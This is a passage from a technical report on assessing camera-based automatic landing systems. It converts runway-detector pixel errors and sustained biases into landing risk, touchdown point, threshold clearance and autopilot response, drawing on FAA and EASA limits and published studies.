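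If a steady 5 m bias lasts long enough for the aircraft to settle on the false path, only 12 m remains before the limit on one side, or about 3.4 standard deviations. The chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 3 in 10,000, some 300 times the permitted rate. A 10 m bias leaves 7 m, or two standard deviations, and raises the chance to about 2 in 100.

A system that lands more accurately than the minimum has more room. The table compares the minimum system with two better ones.

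| Steady bias | Standard deviation 3.5 m (just meets the limit) | Standard deviation 2.5 m | Standard deviation 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | Below 1 in a billion | Below 1 in a billion |
| 2 m | 8 in a million | 1 in a billion | Below 1 in a billion |
| 5 m | 3 in 10,000 | 0.8 in a million | Below 1 in a billion |
| 10 m | 2 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.5 in a million |
| 12 m | 8 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 4 in 10,000 |
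| 15 m | 28 in 100 | 21 in 100 | 9 in 100 |

With a 5 m bias, whether the landing is acceptable depends on the system's normal accuracy. That accuracy matters much less at 15 m, where even the best of the three systems exceeds the limit on about one landing in eleven.

The same calculation gives the largest tolerable bias. One value in 100,000 lies more than 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, so a bias that meets the FAA's figure for undetected faults can be at most

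17 m − 4.26 × standard deviation.

This gives 2.2 m for the minimum system, 6.3 m for the middle one and 10.6 m for the best. The steady 12 m error that falls within the Category I satellite alert limit is too large for all three.

It also helps explain the 6 m at which a Category III localizer monitor must act. A beam could stay just inside that limit indefinitely, and an aircraft following it would meet the one-in-100,000 requirement only if the aircraft's own standard deviation were no more than about 2.6 m. An assessor who applies the 6 m limit to a camera therefore assumes that the aircraft lands noticeably more accurately than the minimum requires, and should check that it does.

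### What the camera adds on a normal day

If a manufacturer put a camera into an aircraft already approved for automatic landing with ILS, the standard deviation measured with ILS would no longer apply.

Suppose the aircraft lands with a standard deviation of 2.5 m, of which the ILS contributes 1 m. Replacing the ILS with a camera whose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 3 m raises the total to √(2.5² − 1² + 3²) = 3.8 m. The aircraft then no longer meets the one-in-a-million limit, even without an attack.

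The same calculation can be reversed to find how accurate the camera must be. If the allowed total error is 3.5 m, flying and wind errors of 3 m leave 1.8 m for the camera, errors of 2 m leave 2.8 m, and errors of 1 m leave 3.3 m. The control mode matters most here, because a camera that is accurate enough with a good autopilot may be too inaccurate when a pilot steers by a flight director.

These figures leave no margin for an attack, because ordinary errors that use the whole error budget already bring the risk to one in a million. To keep the risk at one in 100,000 under a 5 m bias, a developer has to reduce the standard deviation of the total error to 12 ÷ 4.26 = 2.8 m.

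### If the errors are not Gaussian

All of these probabilities depend on the far tails of a normal distribution, and no flight test can check them directly. EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings. It uses such landings to validate a simulation, which then supplies the statistics. A hundred landings with no exceedances would be consistent with a true exceedance rate as high as 3%.

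The double exponential distribution, which produces more extreme values for the same standard deviation, shows how much the assumption matters. The effect depends on which figure the assessor starts from:

- **The maker has shown a one-in-a-million exceedance rate.** The normal calculation is then too pessimistic about bias. Under the double exponential, a 5 m bias gives about 3 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 10,000, and a 10 m bias gives about 2 in 1,000 instead of 2 in 100.
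- **The assessor knows only the standard deviation.** The normal calculation may then be far too optimistic. With a standard deviation of 2.5 m and a 5 m bias, the risk is about 6 in 10,000, against 0.8 in a million for the normal distribution.

The second mistake is the dangerous one, and detector papers are more likely to report a standard deviation. An assessor who has only that figure should treat the smallest probabilities in the table as unproven. The results for large biases are more reliable because they depend less on the tails. The risk from a 15 m bias changes far less between the two distributions than the risk from a 5 m bias.

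### A height bias and the touchdown point

If the camera reads 1 m too high, an aircraft on a 3-degree path flies 1 m too low and reaches the ground 1 ÷ 0.0524 = 19 m too early. By the same geometry, if the software works out the correct height from the camera's estimate of the distance to the runway, a 100 m error in distance puts the aircraft 5.2 m too high or too low.

The permitted touchdown area runs from 60 m to 823 m past the threshold. Suppose the aircraft normally touches down in the middle, at about 440 m, with the flare carrying it beyond the point where its straight path would have met the runway. If the risk at each end is exactly one in a million and the errors are normal, the standard deviation is about 80 m. A low bias then has the following effect:

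| Aircraft flies low by | Average touchdown point | Chance of landing less than 60 m past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 440 m | 1 in a million |
| 2 m | 400 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 m | 350 m | 2 in 10,000 |
| 10 m | 250 m | 9 in 1,000 |

A low bias of 2 m is enough to raise the risk to the allowed one in 100,000, close to the 2.2 m found for sideways bias. A high bias can be larger, because the limit for an adverse condition moves out to 914 m. The aircraft could fly about 6.8 m high before the chance of landing beyond that point reached one in 100,000.

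The vertical tracking allowance fits this budget much better than the sideways one. Staying within 3.7 m for 95% of the time corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.9 m in height, or 36 m along the runway. That leaves √(80² − 36²) = 71 m for wind, the flare and the guidance.

An aircraft that approaches too high also needs more runway. EASA's method for calculating the automatic landing distance takes the average touchdown point plus three standard deviations and adds 15%. For this aircraft, that is 1.15 × (440 + 240) = 780 m before the landing roll begins. A bias that put the aircraft 10 m too high would move the average touchdown to about 630 m, which is within that allowance but leaves only 150 m for random variation. This may not matter on the 3,000 m reference runway, but it could on a runway barely longer than the required distance.

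### Clearance over the threshold

An aircraft can touch down inside the permitted area and still cross the threshold dangerously low. The reference path crosses the threshold at 15 m (50 ft), the same height as in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safe Landing Guidelines*. The foundation warns that failing to meet any one of its guidelines increases the risk of an accident.

The wheels are lower than the point that the guidance steers. If they hang 5 m below it, they normally cross the threshold at a height of 10 m, and a low bias reduces that clearance by the same amount.

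| Aircraft flies low by | Wheel height over the threshold | Where the wheels would meet the runway without a flare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 m | 190 m past the threshold |
| 3 m | 7 m | 130 m |
| 5 m | 5 m | 95 m |
| 7 m | 3 m | 60 m |
| 10 m | 0 m | At the threshold |

Flying errors reduce the clearance further. If the bias is 5 m and the aircraft is also 3.7 m below its indicated path, the most the FAA allows, its wheels would cross 1.3 m above the threshold. But a low aircraft would probably have started to flare by then and would cross somewhat higher.

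For an accurate aircraft, clearance can be a tighter constraint than the touchdown limit. If the touchdown standard deviation were 60 m instead of 80 m, the touchdown limit would allow a low bias of 6.6 m, but that bias would leave the wheels only 3.4 m of clearance before counting any flying error. An assessor should calculate the low bias that each constraint allows and use the smaller one.

The ground before the runway also matters, because a low aircraft starts its flare further back. Both regulators require makers to examine the effect of uneven ground there, and one of their test profiles is a sea wall that rises 6 m to runway level, 60 m before the threshold. Until the aircraft passes that wall, its radar altimeter measures height above the lower ground, which is 6 m more than its height above the runway. A low aircraft, which already has less height to spare, could therefore start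 its flare late.

### When the camera also controls the flare

So far we have assumed that the bias moves the aircraft to a parallel path and that the flare still begins at the right height above the runway. This is reasonable if a radar altimeter triggers the flare and the ground is level. The aircraft then touches down in the wrong place but at a normal rate of descent.

If the camera also supplies the height for the flare, the bias affects how hard the aircraft lands. The reference aircraft descends at 3.7 m/s, so a camera that reads 3 m too high would delay the flare by 0.8 seconds. Without a flare, the aircraft would hit the runway at that descent rate. To show that a landing stays within structural limits, both regulators accept a touchdown descent rate of up to 10 ft/s (3.0 m/s), or the rate used to certify the airframe if that is higher. An assessor who finds a height bias should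 therefore establish which sensor starts the flare before deciding how many metres of error are acceptable.

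## Turning a detection error into metres

The limits worked out so far are in metres, while papers on runway detectors mostly report pixels or overlap scores. To convert pixels into metres, an assessor needs the distance to the runway and the camera's focal length. Without both, the assessor can't tell whether a pixel error is trivial or large enough to miss the runway.

### Pixels, distance and focal length

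A camera forms an image by similar triangles. A point Z metres ahead and X metres to one side appears f × X ÷ Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If the software already knows the aircraft's attitude and its distance from the runway, then

error in metres = error in pixels × distance ÷ focal length in pixels.

The same formula gives the height error, because the camera looks almost horizontally along a 3-degree path.

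The focal length in pixels can be calculated by dividing half the image width by the tangent of half the viewing angle. For the LARD 2.0 images, this is 512 ÷ tan 30°, or 887 pixels. It can also be calculated by dividing the focal length of the lens by the size of one pixel on the sensor. The camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated has a 25 mm lens and 3.4-micrometre pixels, which gives about 7,350 pixels. It covers only about 30 degrees, so the examples below call it the narrow camera and the LARD 2.0 one the wide camera.

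| | Wide, 860 m | Narrow, 860 m | Wide, 5 km | Narrow, 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.97 m | 0.12 m | 5.6 m | 0.68 m |
| 16 m sideways | 16.5 pixels | 137 pixels | 2.8 pixels | 24 pixels |
| 4 m vertically | 4.1 pixels | 34 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 5.9 pixels |

The 16 m and 4 m figures are the Category I accuracy requirements for satellite guidance. They apply at a height of about 60 m, when the aircraft is 860 m from the threshold. At that distance, a three-pixel error corresponds to about 3 m with the wide camera and 0.35 m with the narrow one. At 5 km, the same error corresponds to 17 m with the wide camera.

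The focal length must match the image the network receives. If the software shrinks the narrow camera's 4,000-pixel image to 1,024 pixels before detection, the focal length shrinks in proportion, to about 1,880 pixels, and one pixel at 860 m corresponds to 0.46 m instead of 0.12 m.

The formula also treats the whole runway as being at one distance. On the reference approach, the near corners are 860 m away and the far corners are 3,860 m away. Moving the aircraft 1 m sideways shifts the near corners by 1.03 pixels on the wide camera, but the far corners by only 0.23. If a detection error moves all four corners sideways by one pixel, no aircraft position fits them exactly, and a least-squares solver that weights every corner equally gives a position error of 1.13 m. Moving only the near corners gives 0.92 m, and moving only the far corners gives 0.21 m. An average pixel error over all four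 corners therefore doesn't show how far the near corners moved, which matters most.

### When attitude must also come from the image

Klushyn and colleagues describe a version of their solver that takes roll, pitch and heading from an airliner's inertial reference system and estimates only position, which it can do from as few as two corners. But any error in those angles becomes a position error. A heading error of 0.1 degrees moves the estimated position sideways by 1.5 m at 860 m and by 8.7 m at 5 km. A longer lens doesn't help, because the error is an angle. A camera mounted slightly askew has the same effect.

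If the solver must estimate attitude as well as position from the image, some pixel errors become harmless and others become serious. Turning the aircraft's nose shifts the whole picture sideways, so an equal sideways shift of all four corners changes the solver's heading estimate. On the wide camera, a one-pixel shift changes that estimate by 0.065 degrees and does not affect the position estimate.

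Roll causes more trouble because, on flat ground, rolling the camera slightly moves the runway's corners sideways in the image in the same pattern as moving the aircraft sideways. At a height of 60 m, one degree of roll looks like a sideways move of about 1 m. The solver can tell the two apart only by the tilt of the runway's near and far edges, and even the near edge is 46 pixels wide on the wide camera at 860 m. If the detector places one near corner a pixel too high and the other a pixel too low, the solver estimates 2.4 degrees of roll that isn't there, and its sideways estimate is off by 2.5 m. If the attitude were known, the same mistake would not change the sideways estimate.

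The table gives the standard deviation of each position estimate on the reference approach when the corner errors are random rather than a deliberate pattern. It assumes that each corner coordinate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one pixel.

| Camera and distance | Attitude | Sideways | Height | Along-track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, 860 m | Known | 0.7 m | 1.7 m | 24 m |
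| Wide, 860 m | From image | 2.2 m | 2.6 m | 26 m |
| Narrow, 860 m | Known | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 2.9 m |
| Narrow, 860 m | From image | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 3.2 m |
| Wide, 5 km | Known | 3.4 m | 17 m | 330 m |
| Wide, 5 km | From image | 44 m | 76 m | 830 m |
| Narrow, 5 km | Known | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 40 m |
| Narrow, 5 km | From image | 5.3 m | 9.1 m | 100 m |

"Known" here means known exactly, so the narrow camera's smallest figures are optimistic. A heading that is 0.1 degrees out would still cause the 1.5 m error, even with a perfect lens.

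### Why distance is the weakest estimate

The along-track figures are the largest in every row. One reason is that the solver estimates distance partly from the runway's apparent width. At 860 m, the near edge is 46 pixels wide on the wide camera, and a one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 19 m. At 5 km, the edge is only 8 pixels wide, and the same error changes the estimate by more than 600 m. The distance error from one pixel grows with the square of the distance, while the sideways error grows only in proportion to it.

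The other clue is how far down the image the near edge appears, but pitch also changes this. At 860 m, flying 100 m closer at the same height moves the near edge down by 8 pixels on the wide camera, and so does raising the nose by half a degree. Bruvik and colleagues note that forward movement and pitch shift the pixels almost identically when the camera looks straight at the runway.

An along-track error matters mainly because the path slopes. Suppose an altimeter supplies the correct height, but the camera puts the aircraft 100 m further from the runway than it is. A 3-degree path is 5.2 m higher there, so the guidance shows the aircraft 5.2 m too low and the autopilot flies it 5.2 m too high. At 860 m on the wide camera, the detector would cause this 100 m error by drawing the near edge only about 5 pixels too narrow.

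If height comes from the same image, the errors in height and distance partly cancel. When attitude is known and the near edge is at the right level in the image, the ratio of height to distance is fixed at 60 to 860. Adding 100 m to the distance therefore adds 7.0 m to the estimated height. The approach path is also 5.2 m higher at that distance, so the guidance shows the aircraft only 1.7 m too high, and the autopilot flies it 1.7 m too low. An assessor needs to know which instrument supplies the height before converting a distance error, because the source of the height affects both the size and the direction of the result.

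### Why overlap scores are a poor guide

Many detector papers report intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. If the predicted box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is 1 − s and the combined area is 1 + s, so

IoU = (1 − s) ÷ (1 + s).

A common pass mark is an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, which corresponds to shifting a correctly sized box sideways by one third of its width. From the approach, the runway's box is as wide as the runway's near edge, which is 45 m on the reference runway, so the shift is equivalent to 15 m there.

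| IoU | Sideways shift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 m |
| 0.75 | 6.4 m |
| 0.9 | 2.4 m |
| 0.95 | 1.2 m |

A detection can therefore pass the 0.5 IoU threshold with its box 15 m out of place, which is more than the 10.5 m at which a Category I localizer monitor must act. The threshold allows the same shift at 5 km as at 300 m, because IoU measures overlap relative to the size of the box. It doesn't become stricter as the aircraft descends, even though the aircraft needs greater accuracy.

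Vertical errors can be larger still. A box that is a third of its height too high or too low also scores 0.5. At the near edge, that shift is about 16 m from 860 m away and 35 m from 5 km away.

IoU can also make a harmless error look serious. A box centred on the runway but twice as wide as it should be scores 0.5 with no sideways error. In a three-stage design, the software uses the box only to crop the image, so a second network may still find the corners accurately inside a badly placed box. However, a box shifted by a third of its width would cut off a near corner unless the software added a margin. The effect of a badly placed box on the pose therefore depends on the later stages, so when an attack lowers IoU, an assessor still has to find out whether it moved the aircraft.

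Scores based on corners are closer to what matters. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, used object keypoint similarity, which gives each corner a score of

exp(−d² ÷ (2 × A × k²)),

where d is the corner's error in pixels, A is the area of the runway in the image and k sets the tolerance. They set k to 0.035. If A is the area of the bounding box, a near corner on the reference approach scores 0.5 when it is 1.9 m out at 860 m, or 2.8 m out at 5 km. That is far stricter than an IoU of 0.5.

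However, the final score averages the visible corners, so it can hide one bad corner. If three corners are perfect and one near corner is 10 pixels out sideways on the wide camera at 860 m, the score is still 0.75. If the aircraft's attitude is known, this error would shift its estimated position sideways by 4 to 5 m.

Fritsch and colleagues also trained a detector to find the runway's edges and centre line, and scored the detected lines with a similar formula. They call this score a rough proxy for how useful the lines would be for estimating pose, but they did not measure pose accuracy.

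### How accurate a camera is without an attack

The joint FAA and Daedalean study was an early attempt to turn runway images into landing guidance. According to Fritsch and colleagues, its network cropped the image and then estimated the runway's overall geometry, including the angles of its lines and the vanishing point where parallel lines appear to meet. Newer designs usually locate the runway's corners, which makes their pixel errors easier to trace.

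*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports a network that places runway corners with sub-pixel precision. An error of one pixel is therefore a reasonable assumption for a good detector on images like its training images. Bruvik and colleagues used the same figure in their simulation.

On that assumption, the earlier table implies that without an attack, 95% of the wide camera's height errors at 860 m would be within about 3.4 m if attitude were known. That is just inside the strictest Category I figure of 4 m. If attitude came from the image, the 95% height error would rise to 5 m, which meets only the looser end of the Category I range. Sideways accuracy would be well within 16 m in both cases. At 5 km, the wide camera's height errors would be much too large to meet either vertical figure, although Category I does not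 require that accuracy so far out.

These are calculated values, and real cameras have further errors. Klushyn and colleagues tested their system against differential GPS, a corrected satellite position accurate enough to act as a reference. Their dataset contains more than a million real images, from about 6 km out to touchdown. The system estimated its own position error less reliably than its pixel error. They explain that the calculation is linear, so it misses how small image errors grow at long range, where the runway covers few pixels, and that it assumes a perfectly calibrated and aligned camera.

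Both would make the table too optimistic, especially in the 5 km rows. An assessor should therefore ask the developer for measured errors in metres, given separately for each direction and at several distances.

#### What the LARD 2.0 images can show

LARD 2.0 is a useful public test set for detectors, but its benchmark measures only the detection of runway boxes, not corners or pose. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 images of 260 airports from three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. They kept half of the airports for testing, so a network could not score well by remembering a runway.

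The images also cover much more than a normal approach. Measured from the threshold, the aircraft may be up to 3 degrees to either side of the centre line, or 45 m at a distance of 860 m. Bougacha and colleagues drew equal numbers of positions from three stretches of the approach: 6,000 to 4,500 m, 4,500 to 2,500 m, and 2,500 to 280 m. About two thirds of the images therefore come from beyond 2,500 m, where each pixel corresponds to at least 2.8 m. If an attack paper reports one average pixel error over this dataset, most of that average comes from distances where the aircraft still has time to correct its path. Errors at long range would dominate the same average in metres. An assessor should ask for separate results from the closest images.

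The coordinates in the open runway database were often a few metres out, so Bougacha and colleagues had to establish the true corner positions themselves. They placed a virtual camera above each threshold, trained a detector to find the painted markings, and projected the detected corners back onto the ground, separately for each image source. An aircraft's runway database would need the same care. If both near corners in it were 3 m too far to the left, the aircraft's sideways position estimate would be wrong by about 2.9 m at 860 m and 2.2 m at 5 km, even with attitude known and a perfect camera.

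#### The last hundred metres

The estimate stops improving before the aircraft reaches the threshold, because the near corners of the runway leave the picture. If the narrow camera points level along the runway, the near edge drops out of view about 100 m before the threshold, when the aircraft is about 20 m high. With the wide camera, both near corners stay in view until about 40 m before the threshold. A longer lens therefore gives a more accurate estimate further out but loses the best corners sooner.

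After that, a system that uses only corners depends on the two at the far end, about 3,100 m away. At that distance, one pixel on the wide camera corresponds to 3.5 m. A heading error of 0.1 degrees would shift the sideways estimate by 5.4 m with either lens, close to the 6 m Category III monitor limit.

Fritsch and colleagues developed their line detector for this situation. In their training images, which run from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km past it, an average of 85% of the corners and 94% of the lines were visible. The runway's side edges can still give the aircraft's sideways position when the near corners are out of view. But parallel lines alone cannot give the aircraft's position along the runway, so the system would need another source of distance.

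### How sure the detector is of each corner

A detector can be accurate on average and still place one corner badly. Klushyn and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each corner by adding small layers to a trained YOLO-Pose network, one of a family of fast networks that find objects and their keypoints in one pass. They left the original network unchanged, and the added layers learn how large its errors tend to be. For each corner, these layers produce an ellipse that should contain the true position with a stated probability. The team then used a separate set of images to correct the size of the ellipses.

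The software can use these estimates to discard the most uncertain corners, as well as to weight each corner in the position solver. On the landing images, Klushyn and colleagues found that the ellipses contained the true corners about as often as they should, and that discarding uncertain corners improved this further.

The shape of the error distribution again matters. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs in which the keypoints are people's joints, large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. For one of the larger networks, the claimed and actual coverage of the ellipses differed by an average of 6 percentage points under a normal distribution, but by only 0.2 points under a distribution with heavier tails. The normal distribution fitted the runway images much better, and the landing system uses it because the software that combines its sensor readings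 assumes normally distributed errors. But a good fit across ordinary images is little evidence of how well the distribution predicts errors as rare as one in a million.

The predicted uncertainty is even less reliable on unfamiliar images. When Klushyn and colleagues ran the system on an approach in fog at Charlotte, which was unlike its training data, it failed in several frames, and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently grow with the error. An attack also produces images unlike the training data. A small predicted uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a corner is in the right place, and an assessor should convert the corner's actual error into metres.

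### From a position limit back to a pixel tolerance

The conversion can also run the other way, from a limit in metres to the largest pixel error a detector may make. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, used it to prove that a given set of image changes cannot push a pose estimate past its limit. Their method has four steps:

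1. Set the largest acceptable error for each direction of position and each angle of attitude.
2. Calculate how much each pose estimate changes when each keypoint moves by a small amount. This gives a linear relation between pixel errors and pose errors, and so the combinations of pixel errors that are acceptable.
3. Give each keypoint its own tolerance, as large as possible, such that the pose stays within its limits even if every keypoint uses its whole tolerance in the worst direction.
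4. Use a verification program to check that the network keeps every keypoint within its tolerance for all the image changes under study.

The first three steps are easy to apply to a runway. With the wide camera at 860 m and attitude known, each pixel of sideways error at a near corner adds 0.46 m to the sideways position error, and each pixel at a far corner adds 0.10 m. If the allowed sideways position error is 10.5 m, dividing it equally among the four corners gives tolerances of 5.7 pixels for the near corners and 26 for the far ones. The far tolerance is more than twice the 10-pixel width of the far edge, so sideways accuracy hardly depends on that edge.

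Height is more demanding. One pixel of error in each of the eight corner coordinates can add up to 4.0 m of height error, so a 10 m limit allows only 2.5 pixels per coordinate if all eight have the same tolerance. Over half of that sensitivity comes from the sideways positions of the near corners, because a runway that looks wider also looks closer, and the solver lowers its height estimate. With the narrow camera, the tolerance would be about 21 pixels. Normal flying and ordinary camera errors use up part of the 10 m, so an attack can exceed the limit with smaller pixel errors than these.

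Giving each keypoint its own tolerance makes the method cautious. If both near corners moved outwards by 10 pixels, their sideways effects would cancel, but each would exceed its 5.7-pixel tolerance. Luo and colleagues measured how cautious the method is using 23 keypoints on overhead images of a parked airliner, not images of a runway approach. Their basic limits were 10 degrees for each angle and 4, 4 and 20 (presumably metres) for position. When they pushed every keypoint to the edge of its tolerance, the pose stayed within its limits 99.9% of the time. But only about 3 in 100,000 acceptable pose errors kept every keypoint within its tolerance.

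A pass is therefore strong evidence, though not an absolute guarantee because of the linear approximation, while a fail is very weak evidence. When vehicles or people were added to the image away from the airliner, the program verified about 55% of cases under the basic limits and 85 to 89% under limits 50% larger. When the added objects overlapped the airliner, the rate under the basic limits fell from 42% to 28% as the number of altered images combined in each test rose from two to four.

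The method also verified only small changes, up to 2 levels out of 255 in brightness and 1% in contrast, and it did not cover camera movement. An aircraft on approach moves 70 m every second, so a proof for one image would not cover the next.

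## How long an error must last to move the aircraft

Converting a detector error into metres gives the position error from one image. The autopilot steers by position estimates that software has smoothed across successive images and blended with inertial data, and the aircraft then takes several seconds to change its path. A large error in one image may therefore have almost no effect, while a much smaller error that lasts for many seconds can move the aircraft by nearly the full amount of that error.

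### How a filter reduces short errors

The simplest way to smooth the estimates is a first-order filter. With each new image, the software moves its estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. That part is

1 − e^(−time between images ÷ time constant),

where the time constant is how long the filter takes to cover 63% of a sudden change. With a time constant of 2 seconds and 10 images a second, each image moves the estimate by 4.9% of the difference.

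If the detector is 50 m wrong in one image, the estimate shifts by 2.4 m. If it is correct in the images that follow, the shift shrinks to 0.9 m within 2 seconds. If the detector is only 5 m wrong but stays wrong for 10 seconds, the estimate shifts by 4.97 m, almost the whole error.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because the filter passes an error in full only if it stays on one side. If a 5 m error switches between left and right with every image, the estimate moves by about 0.13 m. If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 5 m, the filter reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 m.

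A filter like this wouldn't work for distance, because at 70 m/s it would lag 140 m behind the aircraft. A practical system avoids the lag by using inertial sensors to predict the aircraft's motion between images, and filters only the difference between that prediction and the camera's measurement. It can also use inertial data to recognize a sudden jump in measured position as implausible, since moving 50 m sideways in a tenth of a second would require a speed of 500 m/s. But inertial sensors measure motion, not position relative to the runway, so they can't reveal a camera bias that was present from the first image.

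### How quickly the aircraft follows

To move sideways, an aircraft has to bank, turn and then level out. The table assumes that the aircraft covers 63% of a commanded sideways move in 5 seconds. This value is illustrative, and an assessor should replace it with the response of the real aircraft and autopilot. The table also assumes the filter described above, with inertial data accounting for the aircraft's own motion.

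| Sideways error in the camera's measurement | Largest shift in the estimate | Largest movement of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m in one image | 2.4 m | 0.5 m |
| 5 m for 1 s | 2.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 5 m for 2 s | 3.2 m | 1.1 m |
| 5 m for 4 s | 4.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 5 m for 10 s | 5.0 m | 3.9 m |

The errors in the first two rows, 50 m for 0.1 seconds and 5 m for 1 second, move the aircraft equally far because size multiplied by duration is the same for both. An assessor can use this product to compare errors much shorter than the aircraft's response time. The movement also depends on the aircraft's assumed lag. A 5 m error lasting 4 seconds would move an aircraft with a 3-second lag by 2.7 m and one with a 10-second lag by 1.3 m.

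The same calculation shows how much the ILS time limits protect the aircraft. If a localizer shifts by just over 6 m and a Category III monitor shuts it down after 2 seconds, the aircraft moves about 1.3 m. A Category I localizer that shifts by 10.5 m for the permitted 10 seconds moves the aircraft about 8.3 m.

US regulations for the microwave landing system, a scanning-beam alternative to ILS, also separate slow errors from fast ones. *§ 171.303 Definitions*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), defines "path following error" as the part of the guidance error that could displace the aircraft. Inspectors isolate it with a filter that passes variations slower than 0.5 radians per second sideways and 1.5 vertically. These limits correspond to time constants of roughly 2 and 0.7 seconds, so a height error needs less time than a sideways error to affect the path. Faster variations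 can still disturb the aircraft's attitude and move its controls, and the regulations assess them separately as "control motion noise".

All these figures assume that the error stays the same size as the aircraft moves, so the indicated deviation eventually returns to zero. If an attack instead froze the reading at 5 m left of the centre line, moving the aircraft would not change it. If the autopilot responded by holding a heading 1 degree to the right, the aircraft would drift 12 m in 10 seconds.

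Simulated drone flights in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) show a similar difference. Neither random noise averaging zero nor a small constant shift caused a safety violation, but a reading stuck at one value did, as did one scaled down to a fifth of its true value.

### Errors just before touchdown

The reference aircraft touches down about 440 m past the threshold, roughly 6 seconds after crossing it. In the model above, a 5 m sideways error moves the aircraft 2.8 m by touchdown if it begins at the threshold, but only 0.6 m if it begins 2 seconds before touchdown. If an attack had already pushed the aircraft 5 m off the centre line but ended at a height of 60 m, the aircraft would be within about 0.2 m of the line at touchdown.

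A late error of this size is therefore unlikely to put the aircraft beside the runway before it lands, but the aircraft would still be drifting sideways at 0.4 to 0.5 m/s at touchdown.

A disturbed localizer had a similar effect on a Boeing 777 landing automatically at Munich in 2011. Another aircraft taking off ahead of the 777 had disturbed the signal, according to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. The signal was irregular for about 8 seconds, according to *Singapore Airlines*, a summary of the accident report, while the aircraft descended from about 110 ft to 30 ft. The 777 began to bank left about 50 ft above the runway, reaching 3.5 degrees. It touched down 420 m past the threshold and, with the autopilot still engaged, ran off the left side of the runway about 520 m later at 123 knots, injuring nobody.

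The aircraft was still over the runway at touchdown, so its position then would have given little warning of what followed. An assessor should continue the calculation through the landing roll as long as the autopilot remains in control.

Late height errors can act faster. If the camera supplies the height that starts the flare, an error can change the flare's timing without first moving the aircraft. With a filter time constant of 0.7 seconds, a detector that reads 5 m too high for one second raises the height estimate by about 3.8 m. If that happened just as the flare was due, the aircraft would start the flare about a second late.

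### Starting offsets that a camera system can correct

To find out how an error affects the flight path, researchers have to let the detector steer the aircraft, so that each output changes the next image. Bougacha and colleagues note that some landing studies do this in simulation.

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) tested a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft, in the X-Plane flight simulator. The aircraft flew a 3-degree approach to Ann Arbor airport at a target speed of 50 m/s, without wind. The vision software located the runway with a neural network, found its corners by matching the image to reference images, and calculated the aircraft's pose. It guided the aircraft for the last 800 m before the threshold, or about 16 seconds.

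"Falsification" means searching for conditions that break a stated requirement. Shoouri and colleagues started the aircraft from a grid of positions up to 10 m to either side of the path and up to 10 m above or below it. They recorded which offsets, measured 800 m from the threshold, led to an approach that met their requirements.

| Source of the aircraft's position | Acceptable sideways offset | Acceptable height offset |
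|---|---|---|
| True position from the simulator | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| Vision estimator | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

The acceptable range was smaller with vision because the estimator's errors added to the disturbance. In some failures, the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the camera's view. A test on separate images can't reveal this kind of failure, because the detector's output there doesn't affect where the camera points next.

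These offsets were real displacements of the aircraft from its path, which the system had to correct, rather than detector errors. This resembles the moment when an attack ends and the camera becomes accurate again, so the results are better evidence about recovery than about tolerance of a continuing bias.

The requirements were also much looser than the touchdown limits. At the threshold, they allowed the aircraft to be up to 106 m either side of the centre line and anywhere from ground level to 39 m high. Large starting offsets usually failed because the aircraft moved sideways faster than 1.5 m/s or broke the limits on its descent rate, not because it ended up in the wrong place. The test stopped at a height of about 5 m, before the flare, so an "acceptable" offset was one the system could correct smoothly, which does not guarantee an acceptable landing.

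In a separate test, the team gave the controller true positions with noise added to one quantity at a time. The search found no failure with sideways noise of up to 6.5 m or height noise of up to 16% of the aircraft's height. That height limit is about 8 m at the start of the test and less than 1 m at the end. The vision estimator's average errors were much smaller, at 0.3 m sideways and 0.7 m in height. But the search tried only five samples at each noise level. These limits also don't show whether the controller could tolerate a 6.5 m error that stayed on one side for the whole approach.

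### A proof for every error within a bound

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied sustained errors more directly. A perception contract specifies, for each true position of the aircraft, a range that the camera's estimate should fall within. The method works in four steps:

1. Collect estimates at many positions and in many lighting conditions, and fit a range that contains a chosen share of them.
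2. Calculate everywhere the aircraft could go if each estimate took any value in its range.
3. Check whether all those paths stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.
4. If some do not, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and try again.

In the second step, the estimate is wrong in the same direction on every image, so the result is more useful for judging a bias than a test with random noise.

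The simulated aircraft flew at 10 m/s down a 3-degree path, starting 2,300 m from touchdown. The vision software was a working pipeline, but the flight model was simple. It included position, heading, pitch and speed, but not roll.

Li and colleagues fitted the ranges to about 40,000 samples, aiming for them to contain at least 90% of estimates. After 12 rounds of refinement, they had a set of lighting conditions in which the calculated paths stayed within the boxes, for starting positions up to 5 m to either side and heights from 118 to 122 m. The aircraft stayed within the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under those conditions, but left them in eight of 10 landings under the lighting conditions they had removed. When they allowed starting heights from 100 to 140 m, the method found combinations of position and lighting in which all 30 simulated landings failed.

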